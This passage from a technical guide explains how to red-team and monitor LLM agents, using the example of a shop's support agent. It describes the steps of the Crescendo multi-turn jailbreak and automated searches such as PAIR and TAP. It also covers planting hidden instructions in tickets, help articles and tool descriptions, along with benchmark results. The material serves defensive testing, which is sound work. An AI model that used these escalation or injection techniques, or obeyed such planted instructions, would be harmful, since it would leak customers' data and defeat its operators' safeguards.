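Searches also tend to need the most prompts where they succeed least often. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP sent an average of 116 prompts and succeeded on 60% of goals. A team with a fixed budget may therefore stop early on the applications that need a longer search. PAIR and TAP work on one stated goal at a time and start each attempt in a fresh conversation, so they can miss goals that nobody wrote down and weaknesses that only develop over a longer exchange.

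### Escalating over several messages

Crescendo, the method that Russinovich and colleagues introduced, uses the longer exchange. It starts with a harmless question on a related topic and moves towards the forbidden request by referring to what the target has just written. In its automated form, it works like this:

1. An attacking model reads the goal, its earlier questions and a summary of the replies, then writes the next question.
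2. The target answers with the whole conversation in view.
3. If the target refuses, the program deletes the question from the target's history, and the attacking model tries a different one.
4. If the target answers, a judge scores how much of the goal the answer fulfils, and that score guides the next question.

An experiment on Llama-2 70B suggests why this works. The researchers chose a mild goal, getting the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two questions about the history of swearing, the model agreed to the final request, which referred to the word only as "it", with a probability of 99.9%. Without the opening question, the probability was 17.3%. When the final request named the word indirectly instead of using "it", the probability fell below 1%, although the rest of the conversation was the same. The model's own earlier text was the main reason it complied,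 and a filter that reads each user message separately would have had little to flag.

Testers cannot store such an attack as a fixed list of questions, because each question depends on the previous answer. A saved conversation is good evidence of a fault, but replaying it may fail if the target words one answer differently. The search also takes many model calls. Russinovich and colleagues allowed ten rounds and ran the procedure ten times per goal, with additional calls to judge each reply. Testers can set tighter limits. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, used PyRIT's version of Crescendo with eight turns and at most two deletions.

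Deleting a refused question also requires the attacker to be able to edit the conversation. Some chat products allow this, but a customer can't unsend a ticket. A realistic test of the shop's agent would leave the refusal in the thread or open a new ticket. Otherwise the scan may report an attack that no customer could carry out.

### Testing for instructions hidden in data

All of these methods can generate the text of an indirect injection, but delivering it is harder. The tester needs a harmless request, a document or record that contains the hidden instruction, and an agent that reads it without being told to. The agent may then make several more tool calls before any harm occurs, and its final reply may look normal.

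A tool that sends one prompt and reads one reply can't run this test, because pasting the hidden instruction into the prompt skips the step in which the agent fetches the record. Some benchmarks instead give the model a prepared tool result, which is closer but still doesn't test whether the agent would have fetched the record or what it would have done afterwards.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks in four simulated environments, an office suite, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and invented data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The data contains marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and AgentDojo inserts the attack there. Within each environment, it combines every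 user task with every injection task. The office suite's 40 user tasks and six injection tasks make 240 cases, and the four environments together make 629.

After each run, ordinary code checks in the simulated world whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might take over the judge too.

Two other features of AgentDojo help testers avoid misleading passes. Each user task comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves it, so the tester can plant the instruction in something the agent will read. Otherwise, an instruction in a document the agent never opens would count as a resisted attack. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an open request from the user. If the agent can't carry it out even then, its failure to obey the hidden version isn't evidence that it is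 secure. This mattered in the 2024 results, where more capable models were often easier to attack and weaker models sometimes followed the injection but failed to complete the attacker's task.

The program also counts how often the agent completes the user's own task during an attack. An agent that stops working whenever it sees a suspicious email leaks nothing, but an attacker can shut it down with one message.

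A version for the shop would first need a list of places where outsiders can write and actions that the agent must not take:

| Where the tester plants the instruction | Who could write there | Forbidden action | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the signature of a ticket | Any customer | Emailing another customer's order | Carl's street name in outgoing mail |
| The delivery note on an order | The customer who placed it | Copying the thread to an outside address | A message to that address in the test mailbox |
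| A help article | Anyone who can edit or suggest articles | Paying a refund after the return window | A new entry in the refund records |
| The description of an outside supplier's tool | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems | Looking up orders unrelated to the ticket | The log of tool calls |

The last action needs the log because looking up a record changes nothing in the database.

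The help article is the hardest case to write an attack for, because the attacker doesn't know which ticket will cause the agent to retrieve it. The instruction has to work whatever the customer asked, so the tester should try it with many ordinary tickets.

### What recent tests found

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested TAP in AgentDojo. The attacking model saw the agent's reply and tool calls, and an evaluating model scored partial progress to guide the search. Ordinary code still determined whether each attack succeeded. Across 80 pairs of tasks, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 24.1% for GCG.

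GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts, or in 30% of cases when it had four tries. Four tries at 5% each would succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures probably come from different variants of the attack or different ways of counting. Either way, the agent would have looked much safer to a tester who tried each attack once than to one who tried repeatedly.

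Instructions that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5. This is reassuring about attackers who prepare injections on a free model before using them against a commercial product. But it also means that a library of injections that worked on an older open model may not show whether a newer application is vulnerable, so testers have to search for attacks against the application itself. Among the models used to write attacks, stronger ones wrote better injections, while some with strict safety training refused to write any.

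Where the tester puts an instruction can matter more than how it is worded. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models with the same hidden text placed either in a tool's result or in the tool's description. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the text in 8.8% of cases when it was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the safer model changed with the placement, so two competent tests could have led a buyer to opposite choices.

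The average effect was smaller, with testing only tool results understating a model's worst score by a mean of 9.1 percentage points and a median of 1.4. Two models accounted for most of the difference. Sakib and colleagues also used the same text in tool results and tool descriptions, so an attacker who tailored it to each might do better in either. If the shop's own developers wrote all the tool descriptions, most of the testing should go to the tickets and articles. If the agent loads tools from an outside supplier, the tests should also cover those tools' descriptions.

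AgentDojo's user tasks rarely require the agent to follow instructions it finds in documents, but real work often does. For example, a help article may legitimately tell the agent to check the warehouse before promising a refund. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which adds longer tasks and useful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data would do badly on AgentDyn.

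### When the attacker knows the defence

Suppose the shop adds a filter for hidden instructions and repeats the scan, and every old attack now fails. The filter may stop new attacks too, or it may only recognise the old ones. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack and little else. Their own test of a separate detector had the same limit, because nobody had designed the attacks to get past it. Those attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and in 8% with that detector added.

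*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt can defeat defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection, so passing a fixed test gives weak assurance. To test the shop's filter properly, the tester would give the attacking model a description of how the filter works and let the search continue after the filter blocks an attempt. Hofer and colleagues similarly assume in their tests that the attacker knows the agent's prompts and tools. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, because secrets leak.

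Real attackers may not go to so much trouble. Bullwinkel and colleagues found in their operations that simple techniques often worked as well as sophisticated ones. They add that most models still take little effort to jailbreak, which would explain why attackers seldom use more demanding methods. It makes sense to run the simple attacks first, but sophisticated ones are still worth testing because a filter that blocks the simple attacks gives attackers a reason to try harder.

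How much adaptive testing the shop needs depends on what keeps it secure. If only a filter prevents Ana from getting Carl's address, the developers should attack that filter as hard as their time and budget allow. If the order tool itself checks who owns the order, they can test the filter much less.

### What automation has taken over

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this volume made fully manual testing impractical. PyRIT now runs attacks such as PAIR, TAP and Crescendo for the team and scores simple kinds of reply.

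People still decide what to look for. The team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards to possible attacks, and it often designs attacks on complete systems by hand. In a video-processing application, for example, testers found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. A specially made video file caused the server to make requests to internal resources that should have been closed to outsiders. The methods described above all write text for a model, so none of them would have produced that file.

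People also judge replies that a model can't assess reliably. Microsoft's testers brought in specialists for subjects such as medicine, and they worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to define what would make a chatbot's reply to someone in distress harmful. Microsoft makes PyRIT, and its account, from January 2025, describes experience rather than a controlled comparison. Models may since have become better at some of these judgements.

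The newer paper by Dheekonda and colleagues proposes automating more of the tester's work. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an agent chooses among more than 45 attacks, adds transformations and scoring rules, writes the program, runs it and prepares a report. The operator can then ask for a different attack without explaining the task again. Dheekonda also worked on Microsoft's study. All three authors work for Dreadnode, and operators need the company's platform to use the agent.

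In the demonstration, the agent tested Llama 4 Scout on 68 harmful or biased goals. It ran 674 attacks, comprising 7,727 attempts, in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but its table lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85% matches 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks. The findings outnumber the full and partial successes by 152, which is also the number of low-severity findings, so the 85% appears to include attacks that the table classifies as refusals. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the replies, which is another reason to check the transcripts.

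Dheekonda and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle to cut the work "From Weeks to Hours". The three-hour figure was measured, but the weeks are an estimate, because nobody timed experienced testers on the same assignment. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They also say that a full engagement would take days.

The paper cites an earlier study, with two of the same authors, that offers some support for automation. In 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may also be more skilled, so automation may not account for the whole difference.

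In the demonstration, the agent attacked a bare model using goals that people had written in advance. Its catalogue includes attacks on tools and on groups of agents, but the demonstration didn't test whether the agent could examine an unfamiliar application and work out what would be harmful there. At the shop, a person would still have to realise that an order number can reveal a stranger's address.

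## How a scan decides that an attack succeeded, and what a pass means

Once the shop's scan has sent its hundred tickets, the developers have the agent's email and tool calls for each one. A judge then decides which attacks worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, so it depends on the judge as well as the application. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different judge can give a very different rate for the same attacks and replies.

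### Three kinds of judge

The cheapest judge searches the reply for certain words or patterns. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time, and follows a rule that anyone can read. It fails when a word's meaning depends on context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that said it was willing to make unethical content. Giskard, an open-source scanner, counted this as safe because its rule treated "unethical" as a sign of refusal. In another case, garak's rule looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed a successful attack because the model left out the colon. String rules can also raise false alarms. A rule that counts every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack would flag the shop's agent for writing "That order isn't yours."

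A trained classifier is a model that has learned from examples that people labelled as harmful or harmless. It can handle wordings that no rule covers, but it recognises only the kinds of harm in its training examples. If those were weapon recipes and hate speech, it would probably not flag an email containing Carl's address.

The third kind of judge is a general language model with written instructions on what counts as success. The shop can include its own rules about orders and refunds, but the model may misapply them. One reply in Brokman and colleagues' collection refused the request and then gave advice on hiding one's tracks online. PyRIT's judge identified the harmful advice but classed the attack as failed because part of the reply was a refusal. Giskard's judge made the opposite error. It marked down a plain refusal to help hack a school because the reply didn't offer users a way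 to report problems, a requirement invented by the Giskard model that writes the judge's criteria.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran one trained classifier and three small language models on the same 596 replies, which people had already labelled. The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Share of real successes it caught | Share of its flags that were right | Success rate it would report |
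|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A team that chose the smallest model as its judge would have reported a 3% success rate when the true rate was 45%. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test any large commercial models, so better language-model judges exist. But a team can't tell whether its own judge is accurate without labelling some replies by hand.

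### Checking what the application did

A record is firmer evidence than a reply, as the shop's refund rule shows. An agent might email "I've refunded your order" without calling the refund tool, or issue the refund and not mention it in the email. A judge that reads only the email gets both cases wrong. A short program can compare the refund records before and after the ticket. If there is a new refund for an order outside the return window and no manager approved it, the attack worked, even if the email doesn't mention it. AgentDojo checks its simulated bank and office in the same way.

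Such checks find only what somebody thought to look for. A search for Carl's street name would miss an email that spells it in Morse code. If the shop pays refunds in a nightly batch, a program that checks before the batch runs will miss the refund. Some harms, such as the agent talking a customer out of returning a faulty kettle, leave no record beyond the text itself, so a judge still has to read those replies.

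*ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, combines both methods. Code first counts the violations it can verify, and a language model judges only the remaining runs. If code finds leaks in six of the shop's hundred tickets and the model flags five of the other 94, the developers can report a verified rate of 6% and a combined rate of 11%. The verified rate is a minimum, but the combined rate could be too high or too low because the model may have raised false alarms or missed leaks.

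### Four scanners in 2024

In October 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu published what they believed was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval, a Meta tool that focuses on insecure and malicious code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and sorted some 35 types of attack into five groups to compare the tools.

Coverage varied widely. garak supplied nearly 4,000 of the prompts and covered four of the groups, but that version had no multi-turn conversations, which only PyRIT offered. Giskard had fewer than 200 prompts, but it could tailor many of them to a description of the application.

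Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 replies by hand to measure the judges' errors. The worst result was garak's, on a group of prompts about bias and similar faults. The tool reported a 23% success rate for one model, with a 26% margin of error. Brokman and colleagues equate that margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. They left ambiguous replies out of the labelled set, so the judges probably did worse in real scans.

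The study concluded that PyRIT's language-model judge was the most reliable, but some of the supporting figures look wrong. For example, it lists a margin of 0.1% for PyRIT's conversations with one model, although the researchers labelled only 45 of them. The 0.1% may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case the margin would be 10%. The scanners have changed a lot since 2024, so the study is no guide to which one to use now.

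### Newer evidence on judges

In 2026, Erez and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, returned to the question with a newer version of garak. They sent 25 categories of attack to three models and gave the replies to garak's judges, most of which follow fixed rules, and to a language model, Grok-4.1. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. The researchers used GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference for the 22 categories. Garak's judges matched those verdicts 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time.

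The gap was much wider in some categories. garak's rules were right in 21% of cases where the attack asked for malware and 2% of cases in a category called Misleading. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no verdicts right, so a score of 2% suggests that the rule and GPT-5.2 defined success differently. The rules did better than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including Leak Replay, which tests whether a model repeats known text. The rules scored 88% there, and Grok-4.1 scored 79%.

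This suggests replacing only the weak rules. Erez and colleagues raised overall accuracy from 72% to about 82% by replacing the few worst rules, which added 15 cents to the cost of each scan. Accuracy peaked at 90% after 17 replacements and then fell slightly. GPT-5.2 also makes mistakes. It agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 replies, so differences of a few points between judges mean little.

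Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found automatic judges less reliable. They attacked four open models in five ways, kept only the replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. They then tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which judged about 90% of Gao's replies correctly, scored as low as 45% on replies from one model.

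Both results can be correct. Schwinn and colleagues had filtered out most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge, so their figure doesn't describe a judge's accuracy over a whole scan. The figure is still worrying because a scan's findings are the replies a judge flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%, although the paper gives 22% as the share that were harmless.

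Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of twenty harmless replies. Schwinn and colleagues tested an attack called Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms, and the lowest afterwards. An adaptive scan that stops at the first flagged reply carries the same risk. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal before concluding that an attack works.

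Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than the best of the three alone.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's mistakes

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of real failures that it correctly marks as failures. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it reports that 8% of attacks worked. The correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models, gives a true rate of 4%:

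```
corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
               = (0.08 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 - 1)
               = 0.03 / 0.75
               = 0.04
```

For example, with a thousand tickets and a true success rate of 4%, 40 attacks work and the judge catches 32 of them. The other 960 fail, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of those, or 48. It therefore reports 80 successes, of which 48 are false alarms.

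False alarms make up a larger share of the findings as an application becomes safer, because more attacks fail and the judge has more chances to mistake a failed attack for a success. Gao suggests a simpler correction for classifiers, multiplying the reported rate by the share of flags that are right. That share was 84% for the HarmBench classifier when 45% of the replies were harmful. If only 5% were harmful and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about a quarter of its flags would be right. The team would therefore need to measure the share again on its own application's replies.

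The 1978 formula also needs enough labels. Suppose people label 100 failed attacks and the judge gets 95 of them right. Its true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so the corrected rate could be from zero to about 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Gao's smallest model, for example, raised almost no false alarms but caught only 6% of successes, so its sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.05.

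### When no attack succeeds

If all 300 attacks on the shop's agent fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each attack would fail with probability 0.99, and all 300 would fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. After only 100 failed attacks with no successes, the bound would be about 3%.

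If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 - 0.99^300, or about 95%. Opening a ticket is free, so an agent could pass this scan and still be very likely to leak an address to someone who sends 300 tickets.

The upper bound also assumes that the judge catches every success. The bound rises to about 1.25% if the judge catches 80% of successes, and to about 5% if it catches 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, warns that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the results. Without those labels, the team doesn't know how many successes its judge misses.

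Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Scans often break this assumption. If the 300 tickets are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the developers have really made only 30 attempts, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. A model running at temperature zero picks the most likely next token every time, so it will usually give the same reply to a repeated ticket, and the repeat may add no information.

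An attacker who chooses his attempts breaks the assumption too. An average rate of 1% could mean that every attack works once in a hundred tries, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. If one attack always works, someone who has read about it on a forum can succeed with a single ticket. An attacker can also drop the ideas that fail and improve the ones that nearly work, as an adaptive scanner does, so his chances can rise with each attempt. The 1% bound applies only to attempts selected in the same way as the scan's.

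### Why rates from different tools cannot be compared

Brokman and colleagues' jailbreak results show how far tools can differ on the same models:

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

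Command R was three times as easy to jailbreak as Mistral Small by Giskard's figures, but Mistral Small was nearly four times as easy to jailbreak as Command R by PyRIT's. Each tool sent its own prompts and used its own judge, so neither ranking is reliable as a general comparison of the two models.

Tools can also count successes differently. If ten of the shop's hundred tickets work and together achieve five of the attacker's ten goals, the success rate is 10% by attempt and 50% by goal. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method's score was based on the best of 392 replies for each goal, while the older one's was based on a single reply. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in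 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, without any jailbreak, to see how much repetition alone could achieve. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, although the two studies used different judges. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so ordinary advice could raise a model's attack success rate.

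Using the same tool for both applications doesn't remove the problem, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rates are still 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because the judge raises more false alarms on the first and misses more successes on the second.

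The shop's developers face the same difficulty when they compare the agent before and after a repair. They need to use the same attacks, number of tries and judge for both versions, and check some replies from each by hand. If the new version apologises at length before giving out the address, the judge may count more attacks as failed even though the order tool is still broken.

### What a pass covers

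A pass means that the judge found no successful attacks, or fewer than the team's limit, among those the team sent to one version of the application with one set of settings. If the shop switches models, edits the system prompt or gives the agent another tool, the old result doesn't cover the new version.

Settings can affect how vulnerable a model is to repeated attacks even when the success rate for a single try stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 49 combinations of the settings that control how Llama 2 picks its words. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% in nearly all of them, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. A scan that tried each attack once would have missed this increase, which helps a persistent attacker.

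A useful report therefore gives the details of the scan. The shop's report might state that 300 tickets, based on 30 ideas, produced no leak on 5 October, that the agent used the same model, tools and settings as in production, and that a text search covered every email and tool result. A colleague can then see what the scan left out, such as instructions hidden in help articles.

In June 2026, Cobalt, which sells human-led security testing, published a survey of 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. According to *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026), automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities for 78% of security teams. Support for fully automated penetration testing, in which software alone stages the attacks, fell from 29% to 9% in a year, while 47% preferred a combination of automation and human testers.

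The 78% is a share of teams, and it doesn't measure how often scanners miss faults. A team that learned of one miss in ten thousand scans counts the same as a team whose scanner misses half of all faults. Teams also learn of a miss only when something else reveals the fault, so those that hire human testers will probably know of more. Some respondents were Cobalt's customers, and Cobalt benefits if companies distrust automation. Still, 47% favoured automated testing for low-risk systems, 22 percentage points more than a year earlier.

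## What production monitoring records, scores and blocks

Once the shop's agent is live, its tickets come from customers, and nobody knows in advance which ones are hostile. Monitoring tools and guardrails often rely on detectors that make mistakes. Because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, most of the alerts from even a good detector may be false.

### The trace of one ticket

Suppose customer 310 files a ticket with a hidden line asking for order 48213, which belongs to customer 845. If the developers have instrumented the application, its code reports each step as a span, with a name, a start and end time, and a link to the step that caused it. A shared identifier joins the spans into a trace, which might look like this:

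```
ticket 7712              sender: customer 310          5.5 s
  search help articles                                 0.3 s
  chat (model)           requests order 48213          1.9 s
  look_up_order          owner: customer 845           0.1 s
  chat (model)           writes an email               2.8 s
  send_email             to: customer 310              0.2 s
```

The spans can also come from a gateway, a server through which several applications send their model calls. A gateway needs fewer changes to each application, but it records only the traffic between the application and the model. It would record the model's request for order 48213 and, on the next call, the contents of the order, but not which account the order tool used to read the database.

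OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines a common format for such records, so a team can switch monitoring products without rewriting its instrumentation. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, for example, a model-call span's name should combine the operation and the model. The application usually sends its spans to a collector, a program that can remove fields, discard some traces and forward the rest to storage. Dashboards and alerts read the stored data.

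OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database company, found no public timeline for making them stable. If an update renames a field, an alert that reads the old name may stop firing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* therefore says existing instrumentation should keep using the old version of the conventions by default and let teams opt in to the newest one. After an upgrade, the shop can test each alert by sending a ticket that should trigger it.

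Every step in the trace above succeeded, at normal speed and cost. Datadog's *What Is LLM Observability & Monitoring?* points out that failures in LLM applications often appear as bad answers instead of errors. A one-line rule could catch this leak by comparing the order's owner with the ticket's sender, but the developers would have to record both themselves, because a general standard has no field for an order's owner.

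### Which traces to keep, and for how long

Busy systems produce a lot of this data, and Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* warns that its volume and cost can grow quickly, so many teams store only a sample. With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace. If the shop keeps 1% of traces, it has a 99% chance of losing the record of any particular attack. With tail sampling, the collector waits until the request has finished and can keep every trace with an error, a refund or a mismatch between customers. This costs more to run, because the collector has to hold all the spans until it decides, and it still discards traces of attacks that match none of the rules. Keeping a small random sample of the other traces gives the developers a chance to notice something they had no rule for.

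Datadog also deletes indexed spans after 15 days by default. If customer 845 reports three weeks later that a stranger has turned up at her door, the shop may no longer have the trace showing how he got her address.

Keeping more text for longer creates a privacy problem. The tickets and emails contain names, addresses and complaints, and the trace of a leak contains a second copy of the leaked data. TrueFoundry, which sells AI gateways, notes that capturing this content is optional under OpenTelemetry's conventions. But developers often need it. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, points out that an engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the data, but usually has to read the prompt and the response to diagnose a bad model response.

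The shop could reduce the conflict by storing customer numbers, tool names and order numbers for every ticket, and the full text only for flagged tickets and a small sample. The rule that compares customer numbers would work without any addresses. Fewer employees would need access to the text, and the shop could delete it sooner than the numbers.

### Scores that arrive after the email

After storing the traces, the monitoring tool can run evaluators on some or all of them. As in a security scan, an evaluator may be a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model, but here it has to judge traffic that nobody has labelled. It attaches a score to each trace, and the tool sends an alert if, for example, the share of tickets with a high injection score doubles in an hour.

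Langfuse makes a monitoring tool of this kind. In *LLM Security & Guardrails*, the company leaves protection at run time to other products, such as LLM Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Lakera, and uses Langfuse to evaluate afterwards how well they work. Langfuse's evaluators run asynchronously, so the application doesn't wait for them and the customer sees no added delay. However, they may flag the email about order 48213 only after it has gone out.

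Langfuse suggests having people label a share of production traces and comparing their labels with the security product's scores. The traces can also show how long each check takes. A check that has to finish before the model starts adds to the customer's wait.

This comparison works only if the trace includes the exact text that each detector received. Langfuse's 2024 tutorial *Example* unintentionally shows why. It includes a question about a motor race and a supporting text that ends with a hostile instruction. The code gives LLM Guard only the question, not the supporting text, and sends Lakera a variable that the function never sets. LLM Guard gives a score of zero and Lakera raises an alarm. Langfuse concludes that only Lakera caught the attack, but these results are not evidence about either detector. At the shop, an injection score of zero would be just as meaningless if the detector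 read the web form's subject line and not the ticket.

### Checks in the path of a request

Datadog sells tools both for scoring interactions afterward and for blocking them. Datadog's *AI Guard* describes a guardrail that receives the conversation around each model call and tool call and returns a decision to allow or deny the call. A fast classifier screens the text first, and a slower large language model examines any conversation the classifier finds suspicious. Images always go straight to the large language model.

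In the default mode, "Monitor only", AI Guard records its decision and lets the request continue, so a denial in the trace doesn't mean AI Guard stopped the request. This lets a team see how often AI Guard denies normal traffic before turning on blocking, but AI Guard blocks nothing until the team changes the mode.

A check's position in an agent's work determines what it can prevent. *Securing AI agents* (Matsuzaki, 2026), a post on Datadog's blog, describes four positions. The table shows how they apply to the shop.

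| Position of the check | What it could catch at the shop | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first model call | The hidden line in the ticket | Nothing |
| Before each tool call | The request for order 48213, a refund or an email | The model has followed the hidden line |
| After each tool call | A customer's record or a poisoned help article, before the model reads it | The tool has run |
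| Before the final answer | Private data in the answer | All the tools have run |

Matsuzaki tested these positions with a harmless request to summarise an issue in a software project. A hidden instruction in the issue told the agent to fetch a secret key and include it in the reply. With blocking turned off, AI Guard passed the user's request and the first tool call, then flagged the issue's text, the call for the key, the key itself and the final answer. Checking at several positions can therefore give repeated chances to stop one attack. The test covers only one staged attack, so it doesn't measure how often AI Guard misses attacks or flags normal requests.

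For teams that want to start small, Matsuzaki recommends the checks after each tool call and before the final answer. These would suit an agent that only answers questions. The shop's agent pays refunds and sends email through tools, so both checks could come too late. For the shop, the check before each tool call matters most.

Some managed services don't offer that position. In the Amazon Bedrock agents that Matsuzaki tested, the developers' own code ran only in the function that carried out a tool call. That function received the call's parameters but not the conversation, so a guardrail there couldn't check whether the call made sense in context. The order tool's ownership check needs only the sender's identity, not the conversation.

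A guardrail that reads the conversation can't replace that check. If a customer openly asks for order 48213, the text contains no injection to detect, and the detector might not have data on who owns the order.

### When a check is slow or unavailable

Datadog gives AI Guard's typical latency as under 100 milliseconds. In Matsuzaki's demonstration, published in May 2026, each check took between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds, and the six checks added more than ten seconds to one request. At 100 milliseconds each, they would add about 0.6 seconds. Neither document includes an explanation for the difference, but Datadog may have made the product faster since then, or the demonstration may have relied more on the language model. The typical figure is also a poor guide to the delay for tickets that go to the second stage, which include real attacks and some harmless tickets. The shop should measure the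 delay on its own traffic, including the slowest 1% of checks.

AI Guard accepts 700 requests a minute by default across all of an organisation's applications, and Datadog can raise the limit on request. Each check counts as one request. If every ticket needs six checks, as the request in Matsuzaki's demonstration did, the organisation reaches the limit at about 117 tickets a minute, or fewer if its other applications are also using AI Guard.

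Beyond the limit, AI Guard stops evaluating model and tool calls. With its automatic and manual integrations, those calls then proceed unchecked, which is known as failing open. If the developers call the guardrail from their own code, they get an error and can decide what to do. The shop could let the agent keep searching help articles but hold refunds and emails until the guardrail is available again. Blocking every unchecked call, known as failing closed, would shut down customer support whenever the guardrail was overloaded, which would probably happen on the busiest day of a sale.

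The trace also has to distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran. In Matsuzaki's sample code for Bedrock, a check in detection-only mode returns the same values when the guardrail service fails as when it finds nothing, so an outage would look like a period without attacks. A separate "not checked" status with its own alert avoids this.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to an application is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests. A million requests then include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal requests. Only about 0.9% of the alerts are real:

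```
share of alerts that are real
  = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01)
  = 0.0094
```

If the million requests arrive in one day and an analyst needs two minutes for each alert, reading the alerts would take 336 hours, or an eight-hour day for 42 people. In blocking mode, the same detector would block about 105 normal requests for each attack it stopped.

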